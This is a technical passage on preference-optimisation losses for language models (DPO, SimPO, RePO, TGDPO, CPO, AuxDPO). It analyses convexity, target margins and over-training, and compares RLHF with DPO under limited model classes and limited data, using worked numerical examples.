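In DPO the log-normaliser A always cancels from the margin m. In SimPO it cancels only if the two responses have equal length, in which case m is linear in the logits and the loss is convex. When the lengths differ, the shape of m depends on the sign of A's coefficient, because A is convex in the logits. If the preferred response is shorter, the coefficient is negative and m is concave, so the loss is still convex because −log σ is convex and decreasing. If the preferred response is longer, m is convex and the loss may not be convex.

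Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the preferred one with 200 tokens and the other with 100, and that β = 2.5 and γ = 1. Let z be the preferred response's logit minus the other's. The slope of the SimPO loss in z falls from −0.0094 at z = −5 to −0.0176 at z = 5. A convex function's slope never decreases, so the loss is not convex. It still has no bad stationary point, because raising the dispreferred response's logit always lowers m, so the gradient on a single pair is never zero.

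The leftover normaliser also matters for likelihood displacement. If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, the DPO margin does not change. The SimPO margin grows if the preferred response is longer, because the fall is spread over more tokens, and shrinks if it is shorter. When the preferred response is longer, shifting probability from both responses to other text can therefore lower the SimPO loss.

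These results concern logits for whole responses. In a token-by-token model, as with DPO, the normalisers of later tokens remain in the margin even when the two responses have the same length.

### What the target margin does

Meng and colleagues compare the target margin γ to the home advantage in Bradley–Terry models of sport, but a home advantage is assigned to one side before the match, whereas γ counts against whichever response is preferred. The modelled probabilities of the two possible outcomes are therefore σ(s − γ) and σ(−s − γ), where s is the scaled score difference between the responses. These sum to less than 1, and to only 0.54 at s = 0 and γ = 1.

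The optimum shifts accordingly. For a response that wins with probability P, the population loss is

−P log σ(s − γ) − (1−P) log σ(−s − γ),

and setting its slope to zero gives

P/(1−P) = (1 + e^(s−γ))/(1 + e^(−s−γ)).

When P = 0.731, the optimal s is 1 with γ = 0 and about 1.65 with γ = 1. When P = 0.9, the same change in γ moves the optimal s from 2.20 to 3.10, and when P = 0.5 it has no effect. The target margin therefore amplifies existing preferences, but it shifts the optimal s by close to γ only when labels are nearly unanimous.

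Even moderate values of s imply extreme probabilities, because the score is an average per token. At β = 2.5, s = 1 (a 73% preference) corresponds to a difference of 0.4 in average log-probability per token. For two responses of 100 tokens, the optimal policy then makes the preferred one about 10¹⁷ times as likely as the other. With γ = 1 the factor is about 4 × 10²⁸. For the same preference, DPO at β = 0.1 would multiply the reference policy's odds by 22,000. Meng and colleagues found that increasing γ first improved output quality and then reduced it.

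### SimPO as maximum-entropy RLHF

DPO came with an RLHF objective from which its loss follows, and SimPO did not. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply one by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] + αH(π),

where H is the entropy, the average of −log π(y|x). The optimum is exp(r/α)/Z, and the same steps as for DPO then lead to the logistic loss on α log π(y_w|x) − α log π(y_l|x).

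Çağatan and Akgün stress that length normalisation and γ do not follow from this derivation and that they add both afterwards. Dividing each response's entropy bonus by its length nearly justifies length normalisation. The exact optimum of that objective satisfies r = (α/|y|) log π + α/|y| plus a constant. SimPO omits the second term, which changes the margin by only 0.0125 for responses of 100 and 200 tokens at α = 2.5.

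Even if SimPO solves this objective offline, training on it online may not work. Çağatan and Akgün tried this with RLOO on TL;DR, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty was stable, every model over-optimised, meaning its reward-model score rose while its summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the 1B model improved on its starting point, but it did equally well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8B model did not beat its starting point at any setting, even when they narrowed PPO-style clipping to 10⁻⁴.

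When the policy drifts towards text to which the reference model gives low probability, the KL penalty grows and counteracts the drift. The entropy bonus instead encourages drift, because it rewards any text to which the policy gives low probability, plausible or not. Reversing the sign of the bonus stabilised the 1B model at the higher learning rate, which supports this account, but it did not stabilise the 2.8B model. Each configuration ran with a single random seed, so the odd ordering of the three model sizes may be noise.

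Çağatan and Akgün attribute SimPO's better offline results to the fixed data set and the target margin, γ. On a fixed data set, the reference policy enters the DPO loss only as one number per pair, β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], in the same place as γ in the SimPO loss. In a DPO run with Pythia 1B, the batch averages of this log-ratio stayed within a narrow range. A constant can approximate such numbers reasonably well, but it cannot adapt to individual pairs.

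### Why a lower loss can mean a worse model

Offline training is safe only while it is short. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with default settings and then until the loss stopped falling. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 21.4% |
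| DPO, default | 41.7% | 30.4% |
| DPO, converged | 30.7% | 17.9% |
| SimPO, default | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| SimPO, converged | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| TGDPO, converged | 43.9% | 34.3% |

The best DPO settings barely reduced the loss, so a good model lay near the start of the descent, far from the minimum.

The location of the minimum explains much of this. On isolated pairs the logistic loss has no finite minimum, so a flexible model can keep lowering it by widening margins. Once the model has learned what distinguishes good answers from bad ones, further steps mostly exaggerate those distinctions, and probability can move to text outside the data. SimPO also doesn't use a reference policy, which may be why it fell so much further, although the experiment does not isolate that cause.

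TGDPO, Zhu and colleagues' method, first trains a model with DPO and uses its implicit reward for each token as a weight. Tokens that this reward favours count for more in the preferred response and for less in the dispreferred one. The TGDPO loss levelled off within an epoch, after 50 to 60 steps at the stronger weightings, and win rates did not fall. But TGDPO keeps the logistic curve, so, like DPO, it has no finite minimum on isolated pairs. "Converged" here means that the loss curve had flattened, which does not show that much longer training would be harmless.

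### RePO and the convex envelope

A curve with a flat floor removes the incentive to widen margins without limit. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, use the loss

max(0, γ − M), with M = log π(y_w|x)/n_w − log π(y_l|x)/n_l.

This is a hinge loss on M, SimPO's score difference without β. The SimPO loss divided by β approaches it as β grows, if γ is measured on the scale of M. Pairs with M above the target γ have no gradient, and all others have equal weight. In one run with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs above the target rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400.

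Wu and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage for RePO. The ideal loss for ranking would be the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 otherwise, but it has no useful gradient. The convex envelope of a function is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. On an interval from −a to b, the envelope of the 0–1 loss is max(0, −x)/a, which has the same shape as RePO's loss. They conclude that RePO inherits the global optimality of the 0–1 loss, and that this explains its robustness to poor local minima.

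The theorem is correct for a single number x, but the conclusion does not follow for a data set. Suppose one parameter θ sets the score differences of three pairs, with M = θ for two of them and M = −3θ for the third, and the target γ is 0.5. With any θ of at least 0.5, two of the three pairs reach the target, which is the best possible. But the RePO loss is lowest at θ = −1/6, where only the third pair reaches the target and the other two are in the wrong order.

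In that example the loss is at least convex in θ. For a network it generally is not, because an envelope in the margin says nothing about how the margin depends on the weights. For any curve f, the Hessian of the loss on a pair has a Gauss–Newton term and a model term, as it does for DPO:

f″(M)∇M∇Mᵀ + f′(M)∇²M.

Below the target margin, RePO has f″ = 0 and f′ = −1, so its Hessian loses the Gauss–Newton term and reduces to −∇²M. For a pair whose preferred response is longer, M is convex in the response logits, so the RePO loss is concave there. SimPO keeps the Gauss–Newton term, so in this respect its surface is closer to convex than RePO's.

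RePO is appealing in practice because it needs only one setting, γ, though its results are sensitive to that setting. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat SimPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points in four setups. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone can account for a point or two. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 1 to 10, SimPO's results improved and approached RePO's, as expected because RePO is the limit of SimPO as β grows.

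### How much the choice of loss matters

Differences of a few percentage points in win rate between methods often disappear or change sign between studies. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 40.5% for SimPO and 37.9% for DPO, while Zhu and colleagues report 39.8% for SimPO and 41.7% for DPO. In the second study, changing DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised its win rate from 34.8% to 41.7%, a larger effect than the gap between the methods in either study.

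Tang and colleagues compared their six loss functions f at many values of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to measure quality. For every f, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and occurred at similar KL divergences, and choosing β well mattered more than choosing f.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found much the same. It gave every method the same supervised stage and its own β, and tuned each over at least six values of β and four learning rates on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. After tuning, every alternative performed about as well as DPO or worse.

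The parabola is one possible explanation. If the best runs stop while margins are still small, the smooth curves differ there by little more than a rescaling of β. The curves separate at large margins, which the long runs of Agarwal and colleagues and the converged runs of Zhu and colleagues reached.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO and SimPO, did better than pointwise losses, which raise the score of the preferred response and lower that of the other without comparing them. Pairwise losses use the difference between the two scores, so a bias that raises or lowers every score for a prompt cancels out. The same bias distorts a pointwise loss, and the researchers found evidence of this effect in controlled experiments and in real data. The performance gap appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

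## When RLHF and DPO reach the same policy

All the direct losses compared so far do without a separate reward model. DPO's derivation shows that this costs nothing in an idealised setting. Written out in full, the claim that DPO and RLHF end at the same optimal policy has five premises:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward r.
- The reward model can represent r, up to a shift for each prompt.
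- The policy class contains π⋆, the closed-form optimum for r.
- The data compare enough responses, often enough, to determine every reward difference.
- Training finds the exact optimum of the reward-model loss, the RLHF objective and the DPO loss.

Under these premises, fitting the reward model recovers r up to a shift, and maximising J then gives π⋆. The DPO loss is lowest when every margin equals the true reward difference, and π⋆ is the only policy with those margins.

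The two methods can agree under much weaker conditions if they need not be right. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, no more and no fewer. Fitting it is then the same problem as minimising the DPO loss, so the fitted reward is β log(π̂/π_ref), up to a shift, where π̂ is the DPO policy. Substituting this into the RLHF objective leaves, apart from a constant,

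J(π) = −β KL(π‖π̂),

which is highest at π = π̂. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a result of this kind for any number of preference pairs and any coverage. It does not need the Bradley–Terry model to be true either. If the DPO loss has several minima, the two methods share the same set of optima, though training may pick different ones.

Their version with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the best DPO policy overall. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by defining the matching reward class as the set of implicit rewards. Ordinary reward models do not meet this definition, because their separate output layer lets a reward model and a policy of the same size express different rewards.

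### Must the RLHF optimum favour the preferred response?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a further premise. It claims that the two methods are equivalent only if π⋆ gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the dispreferred one. By the closed form,

log[π⋆(y_w)/π⋆(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β,

so this condition fails when the reference policy favours y_l too strongly for the reward gap to compensate.

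It fails in the earlier example of a dull and a good answer, where the reference odds of the good answer are 1 to 9 and π⋆ gives it a probability of only 0.23 at β = 1. But DPO still reaches the same policy. The good answer wins 73% of comparisons, so the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which multiplies the reference odds by e.

The paper's proof that the condition is necessary relies on the DPO loss falling when π⋆ is shifted slightly towards y_w, but it counts only the labels that favour y_w. In the example, raising the log-odds of the good answer by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.026 on the 73% of comparisons that answer wins and raises the loss by 0.074 on the 27% it loses, so the average loss rises by 0.001. The proof's argument would also apply when the condition holds, since it doesn't depend on which response π⋆ prefers. The substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response π⋆ favours,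 as stated in the paper's appendix.

With a finite β, the reference policy can therefore leave the trained policy still favouring the dispreferred response, under RLHF as well as DPO. DPO differs from the RLHF optimum for the true reward in its unbounded margin on a pair with unanimous labels, which arises whether or not the proposed condition holds.

The paper also warns that DPO's gradient weakens before a policy overcomes a bad reference. This only affects the speed of training. If the reference log-ratio is −20 and β = 0.1, the margin m is 2 by the time the two responses are equally likely under the policy, and the weight σ(−m) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. For a reference log-ratio of −47, the weight would fall to 0.009.

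On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of preference pairs. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward gaps divided by β averaged 0.20. The average reward gap was therefore 0.02, for which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the preferred response wins 50.5% of comparisons. Preferences that close to 50% are implausible, so the reward model's scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. A gap of 1 would add 10 to the log-ratio, so fewer pairs would fail the condition, though many probably still would.

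The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average log-ratio of preferred to dispreferred responses to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is DPO's with

γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]

subtracted from the margin. Taken literally, this is an enormous number for long responses. With γ = 0.25 and a response of probability 10⁻⁵⁰, it exceeds 10⁴⁹, so the gradient weight would be 1 for any policy that training could reach.

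CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard against 28.9% for DPO, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way. Its lead was larger when the reference model had first been trained to imitate rejected responses. With 20% of the data used for that training, CPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%. This is evidence that an extra margin helps when training starts from a poor reference model. The comparison does not test the equivalence claim because it has no RLHF run.

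### Four cases of limited models

Shi and colleagues keep the assumptions of a Bradley–Terry model, unlimited data and exact optimisation, and ask what happens when a model class is too small. They score each policy by J under the true reward. The three-response example from the discussion of local optima can illustrate all their cases. A model with one parameter cannot represent the example's rewards or optimal policy, but a model with a free parameter for each response can represent both. The table assumes that each pair of responses is compared equally often.

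| Policy class | Reward class | J of the RLHF policy | J of the DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| One parameter | Full | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| Full | One parameter | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| One parameter | One parameter | 0.68 | 0.68 |

When the policy class is too small but the reward class is not, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it learns the true reward and then picks the best available policy for it. DPO instead picks the policy whose implicit rewards best fit the comparisons.

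When the reward class is too small but the policy class is not, the ranking reverses. RLHF fits a poor reward, and its policy maximises that reward. DPO doesn't use the reward model, so it recovers π⋆.

When the reward class and the policy class are both too small, neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. The two methods tie if the classes match, as in the last row, but Shi and colleagues construct problems where the method with the strictly smaller class does better.

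Online DPO can improve on both methods in that last case, because new pairs from the current policy shift the loss towards responses the policy gives. In the example, continuing to train the DPO policy on new pairs moves θ from 2.24 to about 15, where J is 1.20.

This doesn't always work. To see when it should, let δ be the true reward gap of a pair minus the implicit one. The gradient of J is half the average of

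δ[∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)]

over pairs drawn from the current policy. The DPO gradient also contains the slope of the logistic curve. A sampling scheme called PILAF offsets that slope in much the same way as the reward-guided mixtures described earlier, so for small δ online DPO moves in nearly the same direction as RLHF. The approximation gets worse as δ or the range of the rewards grows. A policy class that cannot fit the reward may never make δ small, and Shi and colleagues give an example where online DPO with PILAF does no better than ordinary DPO.

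They tested these predictions with GPT-2-large on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference data set, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, while online DPO won when only the reward model was weak and when both were. With neither weakened, RLHF's advantage grew as they scaled up the rewards. The runs used three random seeds and a 774-million-parameter model, so they confirm the direction of the effects but don't show which case applies to current language models.

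There is a reason to expect the policy to be the harder model to get right. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before it knows how the response will end. The optimal next-token probability is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β), where q is the reward if the token ends the response. Otherwise,

q = β log E[exp(q′/β)],

where q′ is the value of the following token and the average is over that token under π_ref. The policy must therefore represent the reward together with everything the reference model might write next.

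### DPO as a weighted projection

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes geometrically what DPO does when its policy class is too small. If one response beats another with probability P and the policy's margin m predicts a win probability of σ(m), the average loss on the pair is the KL divergence between these two probabilities plus a constant. Minimising the DPO loss therefore projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. The projection weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

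If the set contains the true reward and the data cover enough pairs, the projection returns that reward regardless of the weights. If the set doesn't contain the true reward, DPO learns a wrong one, and which one it learns depends on the weights.

In the example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the probability of the first response always lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0).

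Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the middling response and the worst. The middling response wins 73% of them, and DPO fits this with βθ = 1. At β = 1 the policy gives the middling response probability 0.67, the best 0.09 and the worst 0.24. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85 and the policy ranks the middling response above the best.

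RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the expected reward in this way. J equals the expected reward at the reference policy, where the KL penalty is zero. The penalty can only reduce J for other policies, so any policy with a higher J than the reference also has a higher expected reward.

The failure occurs only when the data set is very uneven. If the other two pairs are equally common, θ moves the wrong way only when comparisons of the middling and worst responses make up more than about 65% of the data. When all three pairs are equally common, DPO favours the best response and the expected reward rises to 2.17.

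Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO, since a uniform reference policy covers every response. This is consistent with the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, which assumes an accurate implicit reward and pairs drawn from the reference policy. Drawing pairs from a uniform reference policy would produce equal pair counts.

The proposed correction, AuxDPO, starts from the behaviour of RLHF when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Two rewards then lead to nearly the same RLHF policy if their difference is uncorrelated with ∇log π_ref under the reference policy. AuxDPO gives every response an auxiliary reward a(y) that satisfies

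E[a(y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref,

and adds it to the implicit reward during training. The auxiliary rewards can absorb the part of the true reward that should not affect the policy. After training, they are discarded.

In the example, the constraint requires the middling and best responses to have equal auxiliary rewards. Setting both to 1.5 and the worst response's to 0 fits every comparison exactly, with βθ = −0.5, so the pair counts no longer matter. At β = 10 this gives θ = −0.050, close to the RLHF optimum of −0.053. At β = 1 it gives θ = −0.5, whereas the RLHF optimum is about −1.0. Practical values of β are usually 0.1 or less, far from the range the theory covers.

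For n pairs, AuxDPO has 2n auxiliary rewards and replaces the constraint with a penalty computed from the 2n responses in the data. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, as they may well be in a model with billions of parameters, the constraint holds exactly only when every auxiliary reward is zero. The auxiliary rewards can then have an effect only because the penalty allows them to violate the constraint, a case the theorem does not cover.

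The reported gains from AuxDPO are nevertheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The model scored 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

### Separations with limited data

With a finite data set, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if the reward and policy classes both contain their targets. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. The reward is linear in d features for each token, and only k of the d weights for the first token are non-zero. This sparsity helps when fitting a reward model but not when fitting the policy directly, because the policy's best first token also depends on the value of the second, and this extra term can involve all d features.

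For n pairs, the squared error of the reward model's predicted gaps is at most of order

k log(d)/n,

while that of the DPO policy is at least of order d/n, however one estimates it. The proof fixes the second token's parameters at their true values.

The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. At that sparsity, with d = 4,096 and ignoring constants, the reward model's bound is smaller than DPO's by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9.

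Reaching that bound also requires finding the best small set of features, which is computationally hard in general. The practical alternative penalises the absolute size of the weights and has an error bound of order √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least of order d², or about 17 million pairs here. With that many pairs, the practical method's bound is about 40 to 50 times as large as DPO's lower bound, so the theorem does not show that the practical method has a smaller error than DPO.

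In a more direct experiment, they trained the same GPT-2-large model both as a reward model and with DPO, using between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model began to outperform DPO.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* derives rates for linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. The shortfall in J is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. If the goal is reward alone, the KL penalty adds an error of up to β times the divergence between the best policy and the reference. RLHF can remove this error by setting β to zero after it has learned the reward. DPO cannot, because its shortfall grows as β shrinks. Its total error is smallest when β is of order √(d_P/n), and is then also of order √(d_P/n). By these rates, RLHF does better if rewards need fewer features than policies.

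At a fixed β and with d features for each method, the DPO bound is smaller than the RLHF bound once n exceeds d/β², or 409,600 pairs for d = 4,096 and β = 0.1. This cannot reflect a real difference between the methods if they use the same features, because reward fitting and DPO are then the same logistic regression, and RLHF returns the DPO policy by the argument about matching classes. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity for this model. The different rates must come from the proofs or from the different limits they place on the parameters.

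The paper also considers a true reward that is not linear in the features. RLHF then has an additional error of up to twice the largest misfit, which more data cannot remove. For DPO, the corresponding term is at most of order β KL(π_θ⋆‖π⋆), where π_θ⋆ is the best log-linear policy. The paper proposes lowering β to shrink this term, but that also makes π⋆ more extreme, so the divergence can grow as fast as β falls. Since β KL(π_θ⋆‖π⋆) equals the amount by which J at π_θ⋆ falls short of its maximum, DPO avoids the error only if the policy class can represent a nearly optimal policy, as in the four cases.

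### Why online RL may still help

Swamy and colleagues ask why two-stage online training does better than DPO and similar offline methods in many published comparisons. This is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none.

One of their theorems shows that sampling from the model can, by itself, add nothing to supervised fine-tuning. It concerns a variant of SPIN, a method that treats human-written demonstrations as preferred responses and the model's own samples as dispreferred ones. With a linear loss, the samples contribute nothing to the expected gradient because the average of ∇log π under π is zero, so the method reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

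Their preferred explanation is a gap between generating and verifying. For example, checking that 97 times 89 is 8,633 is much easier than factoring 8,633. If judging an answer is simpler than producing one, a limited data set may be enough to learn a good judge but not a good policy. RL then uses computation to turn the judge into a policy. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all policies.

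This fits the token-level formula, in which a policy, unlike a reward model, has to predict how a response will end. The two-token theorem is a formal case of the same idea. It also suggests that RL should help less on tasks where writing a good answer is no harder than recognising one.

To test the explanation, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so that a difference between PPO and DPO could not explain the results. They also trained the reward models from the same checkpoint and on the same data as the policies. They found more support for the generation–verification gap than for the other explanations they considered, such as better regularisation towards the reference policy, but they do not claim to have ruled those out.

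### If RLHF stops at a local optimum

Most of the results in favour of RLHF assume that its second stage finds the best policy in the class. The convergence theorems described earlier guarantee this only in special cases, which do not include deep networks in general.

RLHF can do worse than DPO when its optimiser gets stuck, even if it would do better with exact optimisation. This happens in the three-response example with a one-parameter policy when the reward of response A is lowered from 1 to 0.5 and RLHF is given the exact reward. Exact optimisation would find the best policy in the class, which has a J of 1.20, but gradient ascent from the reference policy gets stuck on A, with a J of 0.43. DPO, with equally many comparisons of each pair, reaches 1.12.
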